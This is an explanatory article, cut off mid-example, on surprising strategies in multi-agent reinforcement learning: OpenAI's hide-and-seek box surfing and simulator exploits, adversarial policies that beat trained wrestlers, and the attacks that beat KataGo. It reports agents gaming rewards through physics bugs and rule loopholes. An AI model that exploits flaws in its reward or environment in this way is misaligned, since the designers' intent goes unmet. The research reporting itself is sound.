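# Unanticipated strategies in multi-agent reinforcement learning: documented cases from hide-and-seek to pricing algorithms

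## How agents that learn together produce strategies nobody wrote

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The programmers specify the environment and each program's possible actions and rewards, but leave the behaviour to training. Because each program adapts to what the others do, training sometimes produces strategies that the programmers neither wrote nor expected. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, players learned to ride on top of boxes into their opponents' shelter. In simulated markets, pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without exchanging messages. The usual guarantees for a single program learning from reward fail when several programs learn at once.

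### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that observes a situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. Training changes the policy so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. Nobody shows the agent the correct action, and it can't learn about actions it never tries, so it has to explore by sometimes taking actions other than the one it currently estimates to be best.

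Q-learning, one of the best-known methods, does this with a table. Each entry Q(s, a) is an estimate of the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in situation s and chooses well from then on, with later rewards counting for less than early ones. After every step the agent corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose an entry is 4, the reward is 2, the best entry in the new situation is 5, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The target is 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5, so the entry moves a tenth of the way from 4 to 6.5, which makes it 4.25.

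With a single agent, this procedure is proven to make the table converge to the true values if the numbers of situations and actions are finite, the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, and α shrinks at a suitable pace (Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor, 2018, *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Larger systems replace the table with a neural network, which can estimate values for situations the agent has never met, but the guarantees are weaker. Even the proof for the table assumes that the environment does not change, so that the same action in the same situation always has the same probability of producing each result.

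### When the others learn too

A second learner breaks that assumption. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, an agent facing an opponent that mostly plays rock will raise its estimate for paper towards 1. But the opponent is learning too. Because rock keeps losing, the opponent shifts to scissors, and paper is then worth close to −1. The agent's estimate, which used to be correct, is now wrong, even though the rules have not changed and the agent made no arithmetic error.

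Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call this the moving target problem. Each agent's reward and next situation depend on everyone's actions, so its best policy depends on the other agents' policies, which change throughout training. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a modified form of Q-learning can secure optimal play against any opponent. Where all agents share one reward, convergence to the best behaviour requires strong assumptions about the other agents. For the games in between, including mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, the survey lists no Q-learning-type method with a convergence guarantee. Researchers often go ahead without one and let each agent treat the others as part of its environment. This often works well, but researchers have no theorem to predict where training will end up, so they have to run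 it to find out.

A common way to supply opponents for a learning agent is self-play, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. Self-play keeps the opponent at about the right strength. TD-Gammon, the first program to compete with human experts at backgammon, learned this way. But if a new version forgets how to beat an old one, abandoned strategies start to work again and training cycles through them. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) explains that successful systems therefore usually train against a large and varied stock of older versions as well as the latest one.

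The same paper, from the AI company DeepMind, introduced the word autocurriculum for the sequence of new tasks that agents keep creating for one another as they adapt. It opens with a thought experiment in which one player alone places black stones on a 19 × 19 grid, trying to surround as much territory as possible. The solution is to line the edge of the board, and a learner that finds it has nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia, and nearly all of its difficulty comes from the opponent.

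In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek. They rewarded the hiders when no seeker could see any of them, rewarded the seekers otherwise, and gave no reward for touching the boxes and ramps in the environment. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to use a ramp to jump in. The hiders then learned to drag the ramps away and lock them in place before the seekers could move. A ramp was of little use to a seeker until there were shelters to break into, and it became useless again once the hiders locked it. This is how an autocurriculum works: every action was available from the start, but the reward it led to changed as the other team changed. An agent in this position hardly needs to seek novelty, because it can keep doing whatever has earned the most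 reward so far and still reach situations it has never seen. Leibo and colleagues call this effect "exploration by exploitation".

An autocurriculum does not always produce new strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, agents can cycle through the same strategies forever. In games with few possible strategies, Leibo and colleagues expect the autocurriculum to settle near a Nash equilibrium, while in very large games such as Go, new strategies keep appearing. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by self-play, rediscovered several patterns that human experts use and later dropped some of them for variations of its own.

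### Equilibrium, and what repetition changes

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. It can still be a bad outcome for everyone, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table lists player A's payoff first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
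| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A should defect whatever B does, and the same reasoning holds for B. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and it leaves each player with 1 when each could have had 3 if both had cooperated.

Now let the same two players meet again and again, with a 90% chance after each round that another will follow. Suppose both cooperate until the other defects, and from then on defect for good. A player who keeps to this expects 3 per round over an average of ten rounds, or 30. A player who defects at once gets 5 and then 1 in every later round, which comes to 5 + 9 = 14. Defecting no longer pays. If δ is the chance of another round, cooperation holds as long as

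3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ),

which works out to δ of at least one half. In a single round there is no later round in which to punish a defector, so the threat is empty. The same goes for a fixed number of rounds that both players know: the last round is a single game, so there is no cooperation in it to lose, and the argument then runs backwards to the first.

Repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain. Permanent defection is still an equilibrium of the repeated game, and the theory does not determine which of the two a pair of learning agents will reach. An agent can punish a defection only if its observations include the other player's earlier moves. Tit-for-tat, a strategy from a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, needs only one round of memory. It cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. The dispute over pricing algorithms has the same basic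 structure, with a high price as cooperation and undercutting as defection.

### Falling towers and parasites: the early history

Surprises of this kind are older than modern reinforcement learning. Many early ones come from simulated evolution, which copies and mutates the best performers in a population instead of adjusting one agent's policy. Karl Sims (1994), in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, bred creatures made of blocks to swim, walk, jump and compete for a cube, and his outtakes show what he calls "unexpected methods of cheating". Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) explain some of them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Creatures scored on their average speed over the ground in ten simulated seconds did not evolve the hoped-for limbs, but grew tall and rigid and fell over, some adding a somersault. Others jumped by using an exploit, a flaw or unintended feature of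 the environment that yields reward. They knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a collision error that threw them into the air. The collection also includes cases with several adapting parties. In Tierra, a world of self-copying programs that Tom Ray built in 1990, parasites appeared that ran their neighbours' code to copy themselves, followed by programs immune to them and then by parasites that got round the immunity. Ray had expected to tinker for years before anything interesting happened. In a later experiment with robots competing for food, the researchers expected the robots to leave their signal lights off near it. Some kept lighting up but parked behind the food, where the others could not see them. The organisers chose 32 such anecdotes from 90 submissions, so the collection is good evidence that these things happen in many laboratories, but it does not show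 how often.

### Unscripted, unintended, unpredicted

Stories like these tend to run together three claims that need different evidence: nobody scripted the strategy, nobody intended it, and nobody predicted it.

An emergent strategy is a pattern of behaviour that the rules and reward permit but that nobody wrote into the agents' code or specified in the reward. The hiders' shelters qualify because the reward depended on visibility, with a penalty for straying too far from the play area, and had no term for boxes. If Baker and colleagues had rewarded the hiders for moving boxes, the claim that the shelters were emergent would be much weaker. Even so, calling a strategy emergent is a modest claim, because almost everything a reinforcement learner does is unscripted, including its unremarkable behaviour.

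Calling a strategy unintended requires a statement of what the designers wanted. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues, 2024) formalises a standard way in which the behaviour of several agents can depart from that intent. The designer has a goal for the whole system but has to break it down into a reward and a set of observations for each agent. If part of the goal is lost in the process, every agent can meet its own specification while the system fails the overall one. In one of the paper's test environments, two agents must reach targets on opposite sides of a bottleneck, and each learns its route without the other present. Either route works alone, but when the agents run together, they enter the same gap from opposite ends.

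People can get a result they asked for without having foreseen it, just as a doctor can foresee a drug's side effects without intending them. In a case collected by Lehman and colleagues, a team searched for the fastest gait of a six-legged robot for every combination of how long each foot touched the ground. The team thought the robot couldn't walk without its feet ever touching the ground, but the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Although nobody had predicted this gait, it was a legitimate answer to the team's question.

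A claim that nobody predicted a strategy is the hardest to check, because it concerns what people expected. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, made surprise part of their test for emergence: an observer who knows the design completely still cannot easily see how it leads to the behaviour. They admit that the verdict depends on the observer. Simulated birds that flock by three simple steering rules passed in 1987 but arguably no longer do, since the technique is now routine. A robot that follows walls fails, because anyone who knows that it seeks walls and avoids obstacles can work out that it will follow them. On one reading of emergence that they discuss, researchers would write down their expectations before the experiment. Such a record would be the best evidence, but it is rare. More often there is only a remark in the published paper, written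 after the result by people for whom a surprise makes a better story. Readers err in the other direction. Lehman and colleagues warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome obvious once somebody has explained it. A designer's own statement, even a late one, still seems a better guide than a reader's feeling that anyone could have predicted the strategy.

A strategy can also be partly predicted. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, use the phrase "unsurprising surprise" for novelty that engineers expect in kind but not in detail. Much of multi-agent learning fits that description, since researchers who set up an autocurriculum hope for strategies they have not thought of. Researchers can also predict a strategy once they have seen it. After the falling towers, Sims could predict that bodies would score by falling over, which he still did not intend, so he let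 each body settle before scoring began.

We call an emergent strategy unanticipated if what the designers wrote or said shows that they did not expect it. For each case, from hide-and-seek to language models running shops, we therefore separately check the code and reward, the stated purpose, and the record of what the designers expected.

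## Hide-and-seek: forts, ramps and box surfing

Baker and colleagues carried out the hide-and-seek experiment at the AI company OpenAI, published it in September 2019 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2020. They wanted agents to learn physical skills, especially tool use, without a separate reward for each one. Most of the tool use that emerged did not surprise them, but they were surprised by some behavior late in training and in a side experiment about guarding food.

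### The rules

Each game takes place in a flat arena inside MuJoCo, a program that simulates the physics of solid bodies. One to three hiders face one to three seekers. The arena holds three to nine movable boxes, at least three of them elongated, two movable ramps, and some fixed walls and rooms. The layout changes from game to game. A game lasts 240 time steps. During the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers cannot move and no agent earns any reward. After that, each hider gets 1 if no seeker can see any hider and −1 otherwise, and each seeker gets the opposite. An agent that strays outside an 18-metre square gets −10.

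Each agent receives the position and velocity of whatever is in its line of sight and within a 135-degree cone in front of it, rather than images. It also receives the time left in the preparation phase and readings from 30 distance sensors around its body. It can move or turn, grab the nearest object, and lock an object in place, all at the same time. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

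Hiders and seekers trained through self-play and shared one neural network, though each agent acted on its own observations and memory. Agents with separate networks also reached every stage but needed more games. The learning method was proximal policy optimisation, a standard technique that makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and limits how much the policy can change in one update. It contained nothing specific to hiding, seeking or building. Any benefit to a hider from moving a box during the preparation phase comes dozens of steps later, when the box blocks the seekers' view.

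### Six stages

At first the hiders run away and the seekers chase them. After about 25 million games, the hiders begin to use the preparation phase to build shelters. They push boxes together or against walls, lock them and sit inside, often with each hider fetching its own box. After another 75 million games, the seekers learn to jump in from a ramp. Within 10 million more games, the hiders learn to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area and build their shelter a safe distance away.

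No new strategy appeared for the next 270 million games or so. At about 380 million games in total, the seekers began what the researchers called box surfing. A seeker drags a box to the edge of the play area and leaves it beside a locked ramp. It climbs the ramp, steps onto the box, grabs it, and moves. The box slides across the floor with the seeker on top until it reaches the shelter, and the seeker jumps in. The hiders eventually learned to lock every box before building. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* dates this sixth and last stage to 458 million games. According to Benson's *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*, the games took about five days, with around 4,000 running in parallel. The published curves average three independent training runs, so the sequence does not depend on a single run.

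The last defence only partly worked. Locking every box takes time, and the preparation phase is short. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they discovered the defence, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time.

### Why a box can be surfed

Box surfing depends on two features of the environment. The move action applies a force to the agent's body whether or not the agent is touching the ground. The grab action ties the agent to the nearest object, which may be the one under its feet. An agent that stands on a box, grabs it and moves forward therefore takes the box along.

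Box surfing would not work on a real crate. A rider can push only against the crate, which pushes back equally hard, so neither goes anywhere. In the simulation, the seeker can propel itself without pushing against anything.

The hiders' defence against ramps was also incomplete, because the seekers could still climb a locked ramp even though they could not move it. Quanta Magazine notes that the boxes were too high to climb without a ramp, so the seekers brought a box to the locked ramp and used the ramp to get on top of the box.

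Baker and colleagues present box surfing as the fifth stage in a progression that they offer as evidence of "human-relevant" skills, but near the end of the paper they also list it among the ways the agents exploited small inaccuracies in the environment. The second description seems right to me as far as physical skill goes, because a strategy that needs a force with no physical source is weak evidence of how an agent would handle real objects. Box surfing is much better evidence for the autocurriculum, since a seeker has no reason to ride a box until the hiders lock the ramps away.

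### What the team had expected

Baker and colleagues write that they had believed ramp defence would be the last stage and were surprised by the two that followed. OpenAI's announcement described six strategies, "some of which we did not know our environment supported". Quanta Magazine reports that the team had predicted hiding, chasing and fort building, and that none of the first four stages surprised it. Baker told Benson that box surfing was probably the biggest surprise.

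All these statements date from after the result, but they are consistent, and in them the researchers concede that four of the six stages were more or less what they had in mind. They probably would not have said so if they were trying to inflate the surprise. Forts, ramp use and ramp defence are therefore emergent strategies that the designers broadly anticipated. Box surfing and the defence against it were unanticipated, although locking the boxes is an obvious reply once somebody has seen a seeker ride one.

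The designers wrote the move and grab actions, but they missed a strategy that combines the two and works only when a ramp is next to a box.

### Guarding food by walling in the seekers

The clearest record of a failed prediction is in an appendix, where Baker and colleagues tried versions of the game with food. In one version, hiders could earn extra reward by eating from a fixed patch of food in the middle of the arena, but only while no seeker could see any of them. The researchers wanted to know whether this would change where the hiders built, and the hiders did build their forts around the food. In another version, each piece of food vanished when a hider ate it and reappeared elsewhere in a central square, so a fort had to enclose the whole square to be fully useful. The hiders learned to do this when the square's sides were a fifth as long as the arena's, but when they were a quarter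 as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

The third version dropped visibility from the reward. Fifty food pellets lay across a large central square. Whenever a seeker collected one, every seeker gained 3 and every hider lost 3. The three hiders had seven elongated boxes and the first 100 of 200 steps to prepare, while the two seekers could not move. For the last 60 steps the hiders could not move either. The researchers expected the hiders to build a big fort around as much of the food as possible.

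After about 70 billion time steps of training, the hiders had learned to push the motionless seekers into a corner and shut them in with boxes, instead of building such a fort. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance, then quickly fetched a box for the wall without blocking the other two's way out. They used two boxes to make the trap secure. Baker and colleagues call this behaviour "completely surprising to us".

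Unlike box surfing, the trap needs no faulty physics. The rules stopped the seekers from acting during the preparation phase but did not prevent others from moving them, and nothing in the reward discouraged pushing them. Enclosing two seekers in a corner also takes far less wall than enclosing fifty pellets in the middle of a room. The trap looks like the better plan, and perhaps a careful reader of the rules could have found it. The designers were thinking about how to protect the food, but the reward depended only on whether seekers reached it.

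The result appeared in more than one setting. The original version penalised hiders for standing close to the outer wall after the preparation phase. When the researchers removed that penalty, the trap appeared twice as fast, and one hider stayed inside it with the seekers. When they applied the penalty throughout the game, training took twice as long, but the hiders still got the seekers into the corner by staying near the centre and pushing them from a distance with an elongated box.

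### Runaway hiders, vanishing ramps and flying seekers

Other surprises were plain exploits of the simulation. Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists three besides box surfing.

Some hiders picked up a box and ran away with it indefinitely. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in AI systems, explains that they could do this because early builds had no boundary. A hider that keeps running behind a box is hard to see and doesn't need to build anything. According to Packt Hub, this happened only in rare cases, when there was no explicit penalty for leaving the play area. The published version discourages it with a −10 penalty.

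Hiders also removed ramps from the arena by exploiting contact physics, the part of the simulation that works out what happens when solid objects touch. Benson describes ramps going straight through the outside wall when pushed at certain angles. For hiders, this is better than locking a ramp at the edge, because seekers cannot get onto a box to surf it without a ramp. In a simpler version of the arena, Baker and colleagues removed the incentive by penalising both teams for taking objects outside. They do not describe a repair to the contact physics itself.

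The seekers also learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Baker and colleagues report no specific fix for this, and they left box surfing in the game as well. They call for future research on designing environments without such unwanted behaviour. According to *AI Finds A Way*, the agents kept finding bugs in the simulator after the team had dealt with the missing boundary.

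The six published stages therefore come from an environment that the team had already patched in places. If the team had also penalized riding boxes, there would have been only four stages. Without the penalty for leaving the play area, some training runs might have ended with hiders running far outside it.

### What the progression depended on

The later stages appeared only under particular training conditions, one of which was a large enough batch, the amount of experience used in each update of the network. A large batch averages out random variation, which makes the benefit of a rare but useful action easier to detect. With the default batch of 64,000 chunks of ten time steps each, the agents took 132.3 million games and 34 hours to reach ramp defence. (The rounded figures for the separate stages add up to 110 million games.) Halving the batch to 32,000 hardly changed the number of games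 needed. At 16,000 and 8,000, the agents did not reach ramp defence within the number of games the team allowed.

Variety mattered too. Baker and colleagues kept the batch size constant and removed sources of randomness from the arena:

| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
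| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | fixed | none | 2 |

Two of the versions that stopped at two stages had random starting positions. In these, the hiders ran away and carried boxes as movable shields instead of building forts.

Every version with random walls reached all six stages, and no version without walls got past four. But the researchers removed the walls instead of keeping them in one place, so the comparison does not separate the effect of having walls from the effect of varying them. A wall provides one side of a shelter, so the agents may have needed walls more than they needed variety. The simpler arena offers some support for this, because the agents there still went through the first four stages even though only the doors moved and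 the inner walls did not. They could not lock ramps in that arena, so the hiders defended themselves by pulling the ramp into their room before blocking the doors.

A third condition concerns the critic, a second network that predicts future reward and helps evaluate each action during training. In the main experiment, the critic received information about the whole arena, including everything hidden from the agent. When it received only what the agent could observe, training with the same amount of compute never progressed beyond ramp use.

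The arithmetic of the training method suggests why. It scores an action by adding up later corrections to the critic's forecast V:

A = δ₀ + (γλ)δ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …, where δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Each δ measures how much better or worse one step turned out than the critic had forecast. In the experiment γ was 0.998 and λ was 0.95, so each step of delay multiplies the weight of a δ by about 0.948. A hider that locks a ramp at step 30 cannot earn any reward until step 97, and by then a correction counts for only about 3% of its full weight. Nearly all the credit has to come from the critic, whose forecast of the hiders' reward must rise as soon as the ramp is locked. That is hard if the seekers, the other ramp and half the boxes are out of view.

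Smaller design choices, such as changing the minimum number of elongated boxes or giving each agent its own lock instead of a team lock, could also drastically increase the number of games needed.

These results show that it is risky to infer from a short or small run that agents won't find a given strategy in an environment. If the team had stopped at 200 million games, the results would have confirmed its prediction about ramp defence. With a quarter of the batch size, the team would not have seen even that stage, and nothing in the results would have suggested box surfing.

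### Skills that did not carry over

Baker and colleagues also tested how well the agents' learning transferred to other tasks. They built five tests with the same kinds of objects and actions, and compared agents trained on hide-and-seek with untrained agents and with agents trained by count-based exploration, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it has rarely seen. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tests: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking four boxes in an unknown order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the count-based agents at remembering how many boxes had disappeared behind each of two walls.

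The fifth test was to build a shelter around a cylinder. The hide-and-seek agents ended up no better at this than agents that started from scratch, and learned slightly more slowly, even though they had built shelters over hundreds of millions of games. Agents from the first stage, before any tool use, handled objects about as well as agents from the sixth. Memory for places did improve, with agents from the last stage scoring 20% higher than agents from the first on the task of locking a box and returning.

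The researchers' explanation is that the network's skills are entangled with the game in which it learned them, so further training cannot easily isolate the useful part. The policy did cope with small changes to hide-and-seek itself. The hiders' reward fell only gradually with four to six hiders instead of one to three, or with three or four ramps instead of two.

Outside experts disagreed about how important the work was. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI firm Nnaisense, told Quanta Magazine that he saw no groundbreaking methods, and asked whether the result was surprising after AI successes in the video games Dota and StarCraft. Baker called the agents "so far from anything we would consider intelligent or sentient". In the paper, Baker and colleagues write that the environment's strategy space is bounded and will probably not yield more than the six stages. The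 team had already been wrong once about which stage would be the last, but this forecast has held up so far.

### Replications and faster versions

OpenAI released the code for the environment, but not Rapid, the large-scale system it had used to train the agents. That made the experiment hard to repeat. In May 2024, a user was still asking on the code's *Issues* page whether anyone could reproduce the training.

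By then, Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) had reproduced much of it in *SRL*. They built their own training system and ran it with the original environment settings, network and learning parameters. Their agents went through running and chasing, locking boxes, using ramps and locking ramps up to five times faster than in OpenAI's report. None of the existing open-source systems they tried could handle training on that scale. They also doubled the size of the playground, which almost doubled the time needed to reach ramp defence on the same hardware. Their largest run used more than 15,000 processor cores.

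Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, reduced the amount of experience needed instead. They start with a toy game of up to n rounds of rock-paper-scissors, in which the first player earns a reward only by winning every round. With random play that happens once in 3ⁿ games, so a learner that always starts at the first round needs exponentially many games. If it practises the last round first and works backwards, the number grows only in proportion to n. Hide-and-seek is similar because a hider must make a long series of correct moves before a fort is useful. Chen and colleagues therefore stored situations from earlier games, such as a hider standing next to a box, and restarted training from those where the agents' forecasts were changing quickly or disagreed. In the simpler arena, this produced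 all four stages with half the experience of ordinary self-play.

Both groups include Yi Wu, a member of the original OpenAI team, so they are not fully independent of it. Later work gives good support for the first four stages, but neither group reports box surfing, the stage that surprised the designers. The evidence for box surfing still comes mainly from OpenAI's own runs.

The computation required is becoming less of an obstacle. In *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) rewrote the game to run thousands of copies at once on a graphics processor. Their version reached 1.9 million steps per second on a single consumer card, about 270 times the speed of OpenAI's released code on a 32-thread processor. From the simulator's speed and some preliminary training, they estimate that the 115 billion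 steps needed for the full sequence would take about a day and a half. They did not carry out the full run.

The most recent version, *AgentGarten* (2026), uses a pretrained AI model to play both hider and seeker instead of training agents from scratch. The hider prepares the scene before the seeker takes its turn. Both see the arena only as generated video, act by writing short Python programs, and after every round of five games write down what they have learned for the next round. Hiders built a shelter by round 4, and seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10, after at most 50 games, compared with about 100 million for the original agents. *AgentGarten* cautions that this is not a fair measure of efficiency, because the model had already learned about objects and tools from web data. The model may also have learned about this particular game, since the OpenAI experiment was widely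 reported and the training data probably included descriptions of hiders building forts and seekers fetching ramps.

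## Opponents that win by odd play in simulated wrestling and Go

In 2017, OpenAI researchers used self-play to train simulated bodies in four two-player games, described in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues). The games ran in MuJoCo, the physics simulator used two years later for hide-and-seek. In Run to Goal, the agents start face to face and each tries to reach the far side first. In You Shall Not Pass, a blocker tries to stop a runner from reaching the finish line. In Sumo, an agent wins by knocking the other down or out of a ring. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out. The agents controlled either a humanoid with 17 powered joints or a four-legged "ant" with eight. The reward was generally 1,000 points for a win and −1,000 for a loss.

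An untrained humanoid can't stand, so it would almost never win by chance and learn from the win. Bansal and colleagues therefore added small rewards at every step for basics such as staying upright and moving forward, and gradually reduced them to zero over the first 10–15% of training. After that, the reward depended only on the result. Blockers learned to raise a hand in the runner's way, and runners learned to duck. Sumo humanoids stood in a stable stance and knocked opponents over with their heads. In one run, an agent learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. Kickers moved quickly left and right near the ball, apparently to fool the goalkeeper.

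These strategies are emergent, since no reward term was specific to ducking or feinting, but there is little reason to call them unanticipated. The researchers set out to show that competition would produce complex motor skills in simple games. They do not say which moves they expected, and the only result they call surprising is that ant wrestlers did best when they trained against opponents drawn from the whole history of earlier versions, including unskilled beginners.

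After very long training in the same experiments, some agents did well against particular types of opponent but did not generalise to others, including agents whose training differed only in the random seed. Training a pool of three policies against one another produced clearly better humanoid wrestlers, but not better ant wrestlers.

### Winning from the floor

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, took the fighters that Bansal's team had released and looked for opponents that could beat them without being good at the game. They froze one fighter, which they called the victim, and trained a new agent, the adversary, against it. Freezing the victim removes the moving target problem. If the victim's policy π never changes, its reactions are simply part of the adversary's environment:

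P(next situation | s, a) = T(s, a, π(s))

T gives the probability of the next situation when the adversary takes action a and the victim responds with π(s), which can be random. This leaves an ordinary single-agent learning problem. The adversary received a reward for winning and a penalty for losing or drawing, and had no access to the victim's network weights. It trained for 20 million time steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The victims had trained for 680 to 1,360 million steps.

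In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of games as the blocker, while the ordinary self-play blocker won 47%. The adversary dropped to the ground and stayed there in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without the two touching. In Kick and Defend, the adversary also won without ever standing.

The victim observes the positions of its opponent's joints. To test whether these observations caused the falls, Gleave and colleagues masked them by giving the victim fixed values typical of the start of a game. The table shows the blocker's share of wins in You Shall Not Pass.

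| Blocker | Against the normal runner | Against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | at most 1% |

Masking the runner so that it couldn't see its opponent made it worse against an ordinary blocker. But the masked runner won 99% of the time against the adversary. A body on the floor obstructs the runner just as much when the runner can't see it, so the adversary wins through what the runner observes.

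Odd behavior alone does not defeat the runner in You Shall Not Pass. A blocker that moved at random and one that applied no force each won less than 1% of games, even though the random blocker produced activity in the runner's network almost as unusual as the adversary did. Through training, the adversary had learned particular postures that make this runner fall, while the runner could handle a much larger set of other postures it had never encountered.

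A difference in the rules also contributed. In the original game, a blocker that stopped the runner earned 1,000 points if it was still standing at the end and nothing if it had fallen. Gleave and colleagues describe a simpler rule under which the blocker wins whenever the runner fails to reach the line. The runner had therefore practised against blockers that were rewarded for staying upright, and then met one that could lie down without penalty.

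The attack was less reliable in games where falling meant losing. In Sumo, the humanoid adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45%, less than the best ordinary opponents. Ant adversaries did poorly. The team had predicted this because an ant's joint positions let the adversary manipulate only 15 of the victim's inputs, compared with 24 for a humanoid. But a four-legged body is presumably also harder to topple, so the comparison does not show that the number of inputs made the difference.

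Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate in You Shall Not Pass from 87% to around 10%. A runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against a normal blocker, and one trained against both got somewhat worse at normal play. When the researchers then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, these won at least as often as the first one had. The new adversaries physically blocked the runners by lying down where they would trip over them.

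### Beating KataGo with weak moves

The humanoid fighters were clumsy by human standards, so they may have lost because they were not yet good enough. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested that explanation on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learns mainly by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches a tree of possible continuations, using a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning. The number of visits measures how much it searches. The researchers estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits per move is already much stronger than any human.

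The adversary also used a network and a search, but it learned only from its own moves in games against a frozen KataGo. During its search, it could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started from random play, and the researchers matched it against stronger versions of KataGo as it improved.

The first attack exploited the rule that a Go game ends when both players pass. The adversary took one corner and scattered stones through KataGo's much larger area. A human would treat those stones as dead, but the computer rules used gave KataGo no points for territory that still contained them. KataGo without search passed anyway, the adversary passed too, and the adversary won 99.9% of games. KataGo's network predicted a win by about 135 points on average when it was one move away from losing by 86. The attack used only 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo. The researchers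 then forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and with this simple fix the adversary lost every game.

They repeated the training against the patched program and got a second adversary with a different method. It lets KataGo build a large ring of stones, surrounds the ring and captures it. It also beats KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
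|---|---|---|
| no search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At ten million visits, a single move takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware. Training this adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

The adversary is bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat it as both Black and White, and on a public Go server it played more than 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. So beginners beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. These results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a ranking by strength cannot represent them.

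People can learn the method. Kellin Pelrine, another member of the team and a strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and then beat KataGo without computer help, in 2022 according to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023). Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server, a version of KataGo run by other people. Pelrine also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. The method worked against Leela Zero, an independently trained program, too. The computer adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, but its search was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of Leela Zero's.

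### Why KataGo misjudges the ring

In Go, stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The simplified position below shows part of a larger board. B and W are black and white stones, and the small letters mark empty points. In this example, the outer white stones are safe and the board above point a is open.

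```
W W W a W W W
W B B B B B W
W B b W W B W
W B W c W B W
W B W W W B W
W B B B B B W
W W W W W W W
```

The black ring has two liberties, a and b. If it is Black's turn, Black can play a and try to break out. If White plays a first, only b is left. Black can't capture the white stones inside, because they have two liberties, b and c, and a black stone on either point would have no liberties. White then plays b and captures all 16 black stones.

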